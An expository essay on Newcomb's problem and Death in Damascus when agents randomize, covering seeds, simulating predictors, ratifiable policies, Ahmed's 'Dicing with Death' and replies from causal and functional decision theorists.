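# Stochastic policies, random seeds and what a predictor may know about an agent's randomness

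## Newcomb's problem, random policies and what a predictor can know

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and a predictor who has studied the agent has already settled what is in it: $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this except which prediction the predictor made. The payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* are:

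| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only ("one-boxing") | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes ("two-boxing") | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column, and nothing the agent does now can change which column it is in. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, so it favors two-boxing. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that the agent did it, so the predictor's accuracy matters. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever option the agent takes, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × R and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R). One-boxers average more when R exceeds 0.5005. Neal (2026) derives this threshold in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

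Suppose the agent flips a fair coin, takes one box on heads and takes both on tails. Unless the predictor can foresee the coin flip, either prediction will be wrong half the time. It also becomes unclear what it means to call the predictor accurate. Neal imagines a population in which everyone randomizes, with half the people taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, but cannot foresee the outcome of anyone's randomizing, predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80 percent of the time. To an outside observer this looks like an ordinary Newcomb predictor with R = 0.8. But a member of the first group who knows her own odds can deduce that the million is in the box, so the prediction is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. The evidential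 argument assumed that R was the same for both options, which is no longer true for her.

Neal thinks most discussions can ignore randomization, because a person facing the standard problem typically has no reason to randomize. That view is harder to defend for computer programs, since many of them randomize by design and a predictor may be able to read their code or run a copy.

### Policies, seeds and simulations

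A policy gives an agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. Newcomb's problem has one situation and two actions, so a single number p, the probability of one-boxing, describes the policy. An agent is mixing when its policy gives positive probability to more than one action. The coin flipper, with p = 1/2, is mixing. A policy that does not mix is called pure, which here means p = 0 or p = 1.

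Programs usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an arithmetic procedure that turns one number, the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers with no obvious pattern. The seed fixes the whole sequence. A toy generator multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. From a seed of 8 its first number is 11. Suppose an agent one-boxes if the first number is below 8 and two-boxes otherwise. It then one-boxes on every run with seed 7 and two-boxes on every run with seed 8. Eight of the sixteen possible seeds lead to one-boxing, so someone who knows the code but not the seed can say only that p = 1/2, and studying the code further will not improve that estimate.

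Anyone who has the code, inputs and seed of a program with such a sampler can predict its output exactly, but the output is random to anyone without the seed. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, list what an adversary would need to predict a program that tries to randomize: the source code, the exact machine state that the generator uses, and the exact content of any random input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. A hardware generator takes its numbers from a physical process, so it has no seed to find. They conclude that artificial agents can almost always randomize independently in practice. But they are uneasy about a theory of choice that depends on this, because an agent could conceivably have no independent randomness available.

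A predictor who has the agent's code can simulate the agent without analyzing the code, by running a copy of the program on the situation the agent will face and noting what the copy does. The copy needs random numbers too, and much of what follows depends on where it gets them.

Language models are a good example because the two parts are easy to separate. The network's weights are fixed after training. The network takes a stretch of text and computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. A model asked to choose between one box and two may write several hundred tokens of reasoning before it names a choice. Its p is the total probability of all the texts that end in one-boxing. The weights and the prompt determine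 p, although nobody can work it out just by inspecting the weights.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favors likely tokens. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the model should in theory follow a pure policy. In practice, according to Thinking Machines Lab, commercial services still return varying answers at temperature 0. A predictor therefore needs to reproduce the numerical details of the computation as well as know the seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that makes those details reproducible. Its calculations do not depend on how many requests the server handles together, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. The software also accepts a seed with each request, which makes its output reproducible even at temperatures above 0. Whoever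 runs such a server and chooses the seed can know in advance what a sampled answer will be.

### From one sampled action to the seed

At minimum, a simulating predictor learns one sampled action. In this case, called the separate draw, the predictor runs the copy once with random numbers independent of the agent's real choice, and puts in the million if the copy takes one box. One sample is enough to predict a pure policy perfectly, since every run comes out the same. If the agent mixes, taking one box with probability p, the simulated and real actions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 at p = 0.9 and falls to 1/2 for the coin flipper. Neal mentions a rule from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the same odds, under which a predictor who foresees one-boxing with probability p fills the box with probability p. Neal's remark that accuracy can then be as low as 1/2 follows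 from the same formula.

If the predictor runs the copy many times, the action frequencies approach the action probabilities. The typical error is at most 5 percentage points with a hundred runs and at most half a point with ten thousand. Under probability prediction, the predictor uses this knowledge to respond to p rather than to any one sampled action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues regard a predictable distribution with an unpredictable draw as the realistic case for AI, because an AI can at least act pseudorandomly, while anyone with its source code can predict how often it takes each action. They add that sampling can still estimate the probabilities when the code is too complicated to yield exact ones.

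Their example is a fleet of self-driving cars. Suppose that each day a car picks at random between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers cannot tell which style it has picked that day, so they treat it the same either way. Over months, however, they learn how often cars of that type give way, and if the cars nearly always do, drivers start cutting in front of them. Those drivers are responding to the car's policy, so they would cut in even on a day when the car happened to be driving aggressively.

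If the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the probability p that the agent will one-box, the problem must also specify how the predictor uses p to decide what to put in the box. The predictor might fill the box whenever one-boxing is the likelier action, or fill it with probability p, as in Aaronson's rule. For an agent with p = 0.51, the box would always be full under the first rule but full only 51% of the time under the second.

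With the seed, the predictor can do better than either. Under a shared seed the simulated and the real agent receive the same random numbers, so if everything else about the two runs matches they take the same action, and the coin flipper is as predictable as an agent that never flips. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, bring out the difference with a game of rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice may analyze the robot first. The robot throws rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. If the analysis gives Alice the robot's probabilities, she has learned nothing she can use. If it gives her the throw that the robot is going to draw, she wins every game. (With a separate draw she would see a simulated robot throw rock, answer with paper, and win a third of the time.)

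Kovařík and colleagues also consider a Bob who randomizes beforehand and sends a robot that can throw only rock, only paper, or only scissors. Any simulation of the robot then reveals the throw, whether or not Alice has a seed. Bob's throws are just as random overall as before, but he now makes the random choice before Alice looks, in a place where she can see the result.

Any of these rules can include a mixing penalty, which lowers the payoff of an agent found or predicted to randomize. In Nozick's original problem, for example, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for such an agent. The predictor's knowledge limits how the penalty can work. A predictor who has only a single simulated action can't tell from it whether the agent randomizes, so it must find out another way, such as by watching the agent flip a coin. A predictor who knows the seed knows the action too, but could still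 penalize the agent for using a random number generator.

### Optimal and ratifiable policies

In Newcomb's problem, the agent wants the predictor to expect one-boxing. The payoff is additive. The agent gets $1,000 for taking both boxes, plus $1,000,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing. Sjölander (2026) writes the payoff in this form in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. After comparing theories that always prescribe the same act, he notes that a stochastic theory might still outperform them.

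Other problems reward an agent for being somewhere the predictor did not expect. The standard one, *Death in Damascus*, comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), who took it from a much older story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death, looking surprised, tells him "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there the next day and says the meeting in Damascus was a surprise because the appointment had always been for Aleppo. In the decision problem, Death works from an appointment book written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book names the city he is in. Bell and colleagues give survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0. This payoff is not additive, because the value of being in Damascus depends entirely on which city Death wrote down.

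The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff, including the policy's effect on the prediction. In Newcomb's problem with a separate draw, always one-boxing is optimal. An agent that always one-boxes finds the opaque box full and collects $1,000,000, an agent that always two-boxes collects $1,000, and every mixture of the two averages an amount in between.

Ratifiability, a different test, goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who asked whether an act would still look best to an agent who had finally decided on it. Bell and colleagues extend the idea to policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might choose is best when the prediction it gives rise to is held fixed. Always one-boxing fails because it leads to a full box, and two-boxing would then pay $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Always two-boxing passes because it leads to an empty box, and two-boxing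 then pays $1,000 while one-boxing pays nothing. In the Death in Damascus problem, neither pure policy is ratifiable, because a man certain to stay in Damascus should expect Death there and would be better off leaving, while a man certain to leave would be better off staying. Flipping a fair coin is ratifiable provided that Death cannot predict how the coin will land, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states. Both cities are then equally dangerous, so the man has no reason to prefer the one the coin did not pick.

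"Optimal" and "ratifiable" only describe how a policy's payoffs compare, with the prediction responding to the policy for "optimal" and held fixed for "ratifiable". Neither term settles what it is rational to do in front of the boxes. Many causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer. They can even agree that a rational person who saw the problem coming would try to become disposed to one-box, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are full or empty.

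For each rule the predictor might follow, we can ask which policy is optimal and which policy an agent reaches through reinforcement learning, that is, by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. The answers can differ, as they do in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues prove that a large class of learning methods can settle only on ratifiable policies. In Newcomb's problem, that means two-boxing, which earns $1,000, even though the agent could earn $1,000,000 by one-boxing.

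## Predicting from a separate random draw

Under a separate draw, the copy and the real agent follow the same policy but draw their random numbers independently, so the chance of each combination of choices is a simple product. For an agent that one-boxes with probability p:

| The copy | The real agent | Probability | The agent collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxes | p² | $1,000,000 |
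| One-boxes | Two-boxes | p(1 − p) | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxes | One-boxes | p(1 − p) | $0 |
| Two-boxes | Two-boxes | (1 − p)² | $1,000 |

The prediction is right in the top and bottom rows, so its accuracy is p² + (1 − p)². Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change this, so the predictor is as accurate for an agent with p = 0.1 as for one with p = 0.9.

Those two agents do not earn the same. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives

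1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The squared terms cancel, so the expected payoff rises linearly from $1,000 at p = 0 to $1,000,000 at p = 1. The agent with p = 0.9 expects $900,100 and the agent with p = 0.1 expects $100,900. The optimal policy is to always one-box, which the predictor always predicts correctly.

An agent gains nothing from causing so many mistakes, because harmful mistakes are as likely as helpful ones, whatever p is, and lose far more money. If the copy one-boxes and the real agent two-boxes, the agent gets $1,001,000, the best possible result. If the copy two-boxes and the real agent one-boxes, the agent gets nothing, the worst result. Suppose an agent that always one-boxes lowers p to 0.9. In 9 percent of games it gets an extra $1,000, which is worth $90 on average. In another 9 percent it loses the million, at an average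 cost of $90,000. In a further 1 percent both the copy and the agent two-box, which costs another $9,990 on average.

### Aaronson's predictor

In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson derives the same payoff formula for a predictor who fills the box with probability p. A commenter objected that nobody can predict a coin flip with full accuracy, so flipping a coin should defeat the predictor. Aaronson agreed that full accuracy is impossible but replied that the predictor doesn't need it, because the expected payoff is still highest at p = 1. On this view, quantum randomness in the brain wouldn't change this either, provided that the predictor could calculate the probabilities. When a student raised the coin flip in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson did the same calculation and concluded that randomness doesn't change the nature of the paradox.

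Aaronson's rule and the separate draw are statistically the same. Under both, the box is full with probability p, independently of how the real agent's randomness comes out, so all four rows of the table keep their probabilities. Someone who recorded the contents of the box and the agent's choice over thousands of games could not tell which kind of predictor was used. Aaronson's predictor needs a weighted coin to decide whether to fill the box, and a copy of the agent can serve as that coin because it already chooses with the right probability.

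To follow Aaronson's rule literally, the predictor has to know p, which is hard to calculate when the agent is a language model that reasons at length before answering. A predictor that uses a separate random draw doesn't need to know p, because it only has to run the model once, which is easy.

Bell and colleagues build the same rule into their formal version of Newcomb's problem. Their predictor is supposed to predict the agent's policy, but in their reward function the opaque box is full with probability p. The opaque box holds 10 when full and the clear one holds 5, so a policy earns 10p + 5(1 − p). Earnings rise much more slowly with p than when a million dollars is at stake, but p = 1 is still best, and would be unless the clear box held more than the opaque box does when full.

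Evidential and causal decision theory still disagree under Aaronson's rule. Neal notes that evidential decision theory recommends p = 1 and causal decision theory recommends p = 0. If f is the chance that the box is full, the expected payoff is 1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − p). A causal decision theorist in front of the boxes treats f as fixed, so the best p is 0. If f equals p, as it does when the agent's policy also governs the copy, the best p is 1.

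Causal decision theory's advice reverses, however, if the agent might be the copy. Neal considers a person who knows that the predictor has simulated her, cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and wants the real person to do well in either case. If she is the simulation, one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to what the real person receives. If she is the real person, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If the two are equally likely, one-boxing gains the real person $499,500 on average, so causal decision theory recommends it. Aaronson had made the same argument without the arithmetic. Neal observes that when both instances one-box, the benefits add up to $999,000. This is also the difference between the two ends of the payoff line above.

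Neal's figure of $499,500 does not depend on how often the simulation's choice matches the real one, because one-boxing gains $1,000,000 in the simulation and loses $1,000 in reality whatever the other instance does.

### When correlation changes the payoff

That independence comes from the additive payoff. The general claim is that, if the probabilities of the actions and of the predictions stay fixed, correlation between action and prediction changes the expected payoff only when the payoff is not additive. For two actions the proof is short. Label the payoffs like this:

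| | Predictor expected the first action | Predictor expected the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the first action | a | b |
| Agent takes the second action | c | d |

Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first action, f the probability that the predictor expects it, and j the probability that both happen. The four cells then have probabilities j, p − j, f − j and 1 − p − f + j, and the expected payoff is

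ja + (p − j)b + (f − j)c + (1 − p − f + j)d = pb + fc + (1 − p − f)d + j(a + d − b − c).

With independent draws, j equals p times f. A larger j means that the action and the prediction agree more often than they would by chance, and a smaller j means that they agree less often. Since j appears only in the last term, correlation can change the expected payoff only if a + d − b − c is something other than zero. (When the agent or the predictor never varies, j has only one possible value and the question does not arise.)

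It remains to show that a + d − b − c is zero exactly when the payoff is additive. It is zero when a − c = b − d, which means that switching from the second action to the first changes the payoff by the same amount under either prediction. Every additive payoff has this property, because the part set by the prediction cancels in each difference. Conversely, suppose both differences equal k. Then the payoff is additive, because it is the sum of a part set by the prediction (c or d) and a part set by the action (k for the first action, zero for the second).

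In Newcomb's problem, k is −$1,000, the cost of leaving the clear box behind. Suppose an agent one-boxes half the time and a predictor predicts one-boxing half the time. If the prediction is always right, the agent gets $1,000,000 in half the games and $1,000 in the other half. If it is always wrong, the agent gets $1,001,000 in half the games and nothing in the other half. The average is $500,500 in both cases, and also when the agent and predictor use separate random draws.

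Something similar happens in a population split evenly between people who always one-box and people who always two-box. A more accurate predictor raises the one-boxers' average payoff and lowers the two-boxers' by the same amount, so the population averages $500,500 whatever the predictor's accuracy.

All of this assumes that a dollar is equally valuable to someone with nothing and someone with a million. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, classes both additive utility and utility proportional to money as simplifying assumptions, and recommends testing whether they are credible in the case at hand. In Newcomb's problem, proportional utility isn't credible for most people, because $1,000 matters more to them when the opaque box is empty. If an agent's utility is the square root of the money it receives, the four outcomes are worth 1,000, about 1,000.5, 0 and about 31.6, and a + d − b −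 c is about 31. The coin flipper now does better when the predictor is more accurate. Its expected utility is about 516 if the prediction is always right, 508 with separate draws and 500 if the prediction is always wrong. Always one-boxing is worth 1,000, so it is still the optimal policy.

Neal treats the assumption that utility is proportional to money as a convenience, since the sums could be adjusted until the differences in utility had the right ratios. This adjustment works in theory but is awkward to make with actual boxes. For the square-root agent, the clear box would have to hold about $64,000 when the opaque box is full and $1,000 when it is empty. The agent could then infer the prediction from the amount in the clear box, unless the organizer paid the difference afterwards.

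### Death in Damascus

In the Death in Damascus problem, if survival is worth 10 and death 0, then a + d − b − c = 0 + 0 − 10 − 10 = −20, so the man wants as little correlation as possible.

Let the man stay in Damascus with probability q, and let Death run one simulation of him with a separate draw. The real and simulated men end up in different cities if one stays and the other flees, which has probability 2q(1 − q). The man's expected payoff is therefore

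10 × 2q(1 − q) = 20q(1 − q) = 5 − 20(q − 1/2)².

This is 0 at q = 0 and q = 1 and peaks at 5 when q = 1/2. Bell and colleagues, who use the same rule for Death, give the fair coin as the only optimal policy. In the table, "first action" means one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and staying in Damascus in the other:

| Probability of the first action | Accuracy of the prediction | Newcomb's problem | Death in Damascus |
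|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 82% | $100,900 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | $250,750 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $500,500 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | $750,250 | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 82% | $900,100 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 100% | $1,000,000 | 0 |

The Damascus column is always ten times the chance of a wrong prediction. The Newcomb column keeps rising while accuracy falls and then recovers.

*Death in Damascus* calls mixing the standard reply for a man who would otherwise keep changing his mind. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives the man a coin that Death cannot predict and lets Death toss a coin too. Evidential decision theory then prescribes that the man toss his coin. If his coin is fair, this setup is equivalent to predicting from a separate draw, because running a copy of him amounts to Death tossing a coin.

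It is nonetheless strange that randomizing helps. If Death's choice of city did not depend on the man's policy, a mixed policy would earn an average of what staying and fleeing earn, which cannot exceed the better of the two. Zollman (2019), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several justifications for random choice and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences. The separate draw provides a fairly simple justification, at least for someone choosing a policy in advance. The policy runs twice, once in the copy and once in the real man, and only a mixed policy can send them to different cities.

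This also suggests a test for when mixing pays under a separate draw. In the notation of the proof, f now equals p and j equals p², so the expected payoff is

p²a + (1 − p)²d + 2p(1 − p) × (b + c)/2.

The three weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of a, d and the average payoff from a wrong prediction, (b + c)/2. If a or d is at least as large as (b + c)/2, no mixture can beat the better pure policy. If (b + c)/2 is larger than both, moving slightly away from the better pure policy raises the expected payoff, so the optimal policy mixes. In Newcomb's problem, a wrong prediction is worth $500,500 on average, less than the $1,000,000 from a correct prediction of one-boxing, so no mixture beats one-boxing. In Death in Damascus, a wrong prediction is worth 10 and a right one is worth 0, so the optimal policy mixes.

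Mixing can be harmful. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game against an opponent who samples from the agent's own policy, which is effectively a separate draw. Both players get 2 if they both choose the first action, 1 if they both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p² + (1 − p)². One ratifiable policy has p = 1/3, and its expected payoff of 2/3 is the lowest of any policy in the game, whereas always taking the first action earns 2.

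### Does a coin beat the predictor?

People new to Newcomb's problem often propose tossing a coin. In 2026 a forum user called DahGangalang suggested taking both boxes on heads and one on tails, and wondered what a superintelligent predictor would do about the million. If "beating" the predictor means making its prediction unreliable, the coin succeeds, because it lowers the accuracy of a separate draw to 1/2, and no policy can lower it further.

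On average, the coin flipper earns $499,500 less per game than someone who always one-boxes. The flipper comes out $1,000 ahead in a quarter of games, level in another quarter, $999,000 behind in a third quarter, and $1,000,000 behind in the last quarter.

For someone who would otherwise have taken both boxes, flipping the coin raises the expected payoff from $1,000 to $500,500. The gain comes from the copy one-boxing half the time, not from the predictor's mistakes. A predictor who foresaw every toss, and filled the box whenever the coin was going to land on one-boxing, would leave the flipper with the same $500,500 on average.

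In a reply to DahGangalang, another user suggested a weighted coin and guessed that the best p is arbitrarily close to 1. Under a separate draw, the best p is exactly 1. With p = 0.99, the agent gains an average of $10 by sometimes taking the clear box but loses an average of $10,000 because the copy sometimes two-boxes. The guess is closer to correct if the predictor runs several copies and goes with the majority, since one copy two-boxing doesn't necessarily mean the box will be empty.

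The claim holds up better in the Damascus case, where the man survives exactly when Death predicts wrongly. Tossing a coin lets him survive half the time, whereas he always dies if he follows a pure policy. The coin toss still has an expected value of only 5 out of a possible 10.

The man also needs a real coin, because people are bad at choosing randomly in their heads. Aaronson once wrote a simple program to guess which of two keys a person would press next, and challenged people to be unpredictable. The program was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, and Aaronson could not beat it even though he knew how it worked. A man who picked his city in his head would survive only 20 to 30 percent of the time if Death could predict him that well, and his expected payoff would drop from 5 to between 2 and 3. In Newcomb's problem, being this predictable would not lower his average payoff, provided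 that he still one-boxed half the time and the box was still full half the time.

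## Whether to pay for a coin the predictor cannot foresee

A coin toss that Death cannot foresee saves the man in Damascus half the time, and so far it has been free. "Dicing with Death" (2014), by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, adds a small fee. Death has already chosen a city and cannot change it. A merchant offers to toss a fair coin for the fee, and the man goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death knew in advance whether the man would accept the offer, but not how the coin would land. If the man refuses and picks a city himself, Death will have foreseen which one.

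With survival worth 10 and a fee of 1, the payoffs are:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | 9 or −1, equally likely | 9 or −1, equally likely |

People who buy the toss average 4, while those who refuse it average about 0 because Death nearly always finds them. Ahmed thinks the man clearly should buy it, and uses the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory.

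### Ahmed's argument

Evidential decision theory weights each act's payoffs by the probability of Death's location given that act. If Death foresees unaided choices with accuracy r, staying and leaving are each worth 10(1 − r), while the toss is worth 4. The man should therefore buy the toss if r is above 0.6, and if r is 1, he should pay any fee below 5.

Nothing the man does now affects where Death is, so causal decision theory uses the same probabilities for every act. If m is the man's probability that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 10(1 − m) and leaving is worth 10m. The toss is worth the average of these two values minus the fee, so it is always worth 5 − 1 = 4. Since the values of staying and leaving add up to 10, at least one of them is 5 or more, so it beats the toss whatever m is. An undecided man, with m = 1/2, values either city at 5 and the toss at 4. Cutting the fee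 to 0.01 would raise the toss to 4.99, which is still less than 5.

Yucheng Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends causal decision theory but accepts this proof. Lu sets out Ahmed's argument in three premises:

1. Causal decision theory does not recommend buying the toss.
2. Buying the toss is the only rational thing to do.
3. A theory that fails to recommend the only rational option cannot be the correct theory.

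It follows that causal decision theory is not the correct theory.

Lu also contrasts the case with Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing pays more whatever the predictor did, so a causal reasoner in front of the boxes can ignore the probabilities. In Damascus, neither city beats the toss in both columns of the table. The causal reasoner always prefers one of the cities to the toss, but which one depends on m, and m depends on what he expects himself to do.

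### Deliberating to a tie

The philosopher James Joyce argues that a rational agent should not act on the first value of m that comes to mind. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain how his version of causal decision theory works. Suppose the man starts out 90 percent sure that he will stay, and Death is a perfect predictor. Then m is 0.9, so staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth 9, which gives him a reason to leave. But as he leans toward leaving, he should increasingly expect Death in Aleppo, which makes leaving look worse. He keeps adjusting his expectations in small steps until they stop changing.

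They stop when he thinks he is equally likely to stay or leave. Each city is then worth 5, the toss is worth 4, and he is sure that he won't buy it. Lu proves that the toss drops out by showing that any option that still has some probability at the end must be tied for best, and that the toss never is.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what the man should do next. William Harper thinks he should choose each city with probability 1/2, having "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device." Harper (1986) adds that needing a mixed strategy is no more a defect here than in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory tells the man only what to believe at this point. Joyce thinks either city is permissible and the man may simply pick one, where picking means choosing between equally good options for no reason. Joyce therefore rejects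 the second premise, holding that the man can rationally pick a city but cannot rationally pay for the toss.

Joyce suggests that people who want to pay for the coin are confusing a one-step version of the problem with a two-step version. Gallow reports this explanation in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection to which Joyce contributed. In Gallow's example, an evil genius who predicts choices with 60 percent accuracy has poisoned one of two vials, and using a coin raises the drinker's chance of survival from 40 to 50 percent. In the one-step version, the drinker chooses between the left vial, the right vial and the coin. In the two-step version, the drinker first decides whether to use the coin, and picks a vial later if the answer is no. Causal decision theory recommends the coin in the two-step version, because refusing it would cause the drinker to pick a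 vial later, and drinkers tend to pick the poisoned one.

In Damascus, the merchant's sales therefore depend on how he words the offer. Causal reasoners won't buy the coin if he asks "Aleppo, Damascus or the coin?", but they all will if he asks "Coin or no coin?" and leaves the choice of city for later, because they then compare 4 with the coin to 0 without it. Death's city is fixed before either question, and the chances of survival are the same in both versions.

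Gallow does not object in general to treating a two-step decision differently, but sees no reason to do so here. In both versions, the agent stops reasoning and picks arbitrarily, and the pick probably leads to death. A forum post, *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, argues that adding an intermediate step with no causal consequences turns Joyce's theory into a different one, functional decision theory. Joyce may be right about where the intuition comes from, but that still gives a man who hears only the first question no good reason to accept worse odds.

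### What Death can foresee

Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee the man's pick but not the coin. Schwarz (2017), in the blog post *Dicing with death*, considers the alternatives. In Schwarz's comparison, the causal reasoner remains undecided until something in his head breaks the tie, while the evidential reasoner settles on one of the three acts. With a fee of 1, their average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
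|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the pick | 5 | 4 |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The pick only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's case is the third row. The causal reasoner does better in the first two rows, but only because the evidential reasoner has to settle on an act. If the evidential reasoner could also leave the choice to his own indecision, he would do so in both rows and average 5.

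Lu doubts that the third row makes sense, asking how Death could know which city the man will pick if the man himself doesn't. One explanation Lu considers is that Death fits statistical models to the man's past behavior. Lu objects that the man has never been in this situation, and that meeting Death may change how he behaves. But Death could predict his choice just by knowing how he tends to break ties. Aaronson's key-press program predicted people's choices this way without any information about their reasons. If Death predicts as well as that program, the toss is worth buying.

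The other explanation Lu considers is that Death simulates the man's thinking. Lu objects that the simulated man would reach the same tie and get no further, so Death would learn nothing about the pick. This is right if Death simulates only the man's reasoning, but a simulation that also includes whatever breaks the tie will make the same pick.

A computer program can easily satisfy Ahmed's assumption. If a program breaks ties with a pseudorandom generator whose seed the predictor has, but can pay to use a hardware generator instead, it is in the same position as the man with the merchant. Levinstein and Soares make a similar assumption about people. They let the man flip a mental coin but stipulate that Death can foresee how it lands, because the story requires Death to predict accurately.

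### When no choice is stable

If Death can foresee which city an undecided man will pick, Schwarz thinks causal decision theory does not recommend staying undecided. The usual models value indecision at the average of the options, which here is 5. But such a man is certain to die, so his indecision is worth 0. Going straight to Aleppo looks better to him, because he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. But whatever he decides, another option then looks better. If he decides on Aleppo, he should expect Death there. If he decides to buy the toss, he should again think Death equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo for free is worth 5, while the toss is worth 4.

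Schwarz therefore questions the second premise differently from Joyce, suggesting that perhaps none of the options is rational. To make the toss less appealing, Schwarz changes the offer so that the man would lose both arms by accepting it. A man who expects to accept this offer should also think he has a fair chance of surviving in Aleppo with his arms intact. Schwarz suspects that people favor the toss because both cities are clearly bad choices and they assume that some option must be rational.

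The man still has to do something. Schwarz lists several responses in *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021). One could say that every option is forbidden, that decision theory gives no answer, or that it is indeterminate what the man may do. One could also add a backup rule for choosing among unstable options. Schwarz is unsure which is best, but wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and those instructions should cover as many cases as possible. Gallow replied in a comment that indecision should not count as an option, because the theory would then both require and forbid it. Schwarz agreed that it is not an option, but said that a theory that recommends indecision has to take its downsides into account.

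Schwarz's earlier post contains a candidate for the backup rule. The rule ranks the man's possible states of mind by how well he can expect to do while in them, and deciding to buy the toss comes first, with 4 against 0. If causal decision theory included this rule, it would recommend the toss, and Ahmed's first premise would be false. But the rule uses the same measure as the rival theory, evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how well the man can expect to do given that he has decided on them.

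### Should refusers blame their luck?

Lu also argues that refusing is right even if the case makes sense and the man has no other way to randomize. Lu compares two penalty kicks. In the first, the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of shots by reading the kicker's muscles and face. A gadget can randomize the direction of the kick at the last moment, but it leaves a small scar on the kicker's hand. Most people would use it, and doing so is rational under causal decision theory, because the gadget deprives the goalkeeper of the information he was about to use. In the second, the goalkeeper has the same record but predicts the shot as soon as the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget now only leaves a scar, and that Ahmed's case resembles this one.

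The second case is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept causal decision theory. If the goalkeeper really does stop 99 percent of unaided shots with his eyes closed, kickers without the gadget score 1 percent of the time and kickers with it score about half the time, so the gadget seems worth the scar.

Lu, who objects to the third premise, concedes that causal reasoners would fare badly in Ahmed's case but blames the situation, not the theory. Lu argues that one can always invent a demon who punishes people for reasoning as causal decision theorists, and that this would hardly refute the theory. But Ahmed's Death does not punish anyone for how they reason. He goes where he expects the man to be, and a causal reasoner who bought the toss would survive as often as anyone else who bought it.

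A standard defense of two-boxing does not help here either. When one-boxers point to their winnings, Joyce answers that the comparison is unfair because one-boxers had a full opaque box and therefore better options. In Ahmed's case, buyers and refusers have equally good options, since each faces one safe city, one fatal city and a toss that costs 1. A refuser who dies would have survived in the other city, but he had no way of knowing which city that was.

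### Functional decision theory

Levinstein and Soares agree with Ahmed that the man should buy, and that the versions of causal decision theory they discuss get the case wrong. They propose functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure, taking into account everything that depends on that output. If Death predicts the man by running a copy of his procedure, the output "stay" puts both of them in Damascus and the output "leave" puts both of them in Aleppo, so each is worth 0. If the output is "buy", Death learns that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land, so buying is worth 4. The man's choice and Death's agree because they come from the same calculation, and the man's doesn't cause Death's unless the man is himself the copy.

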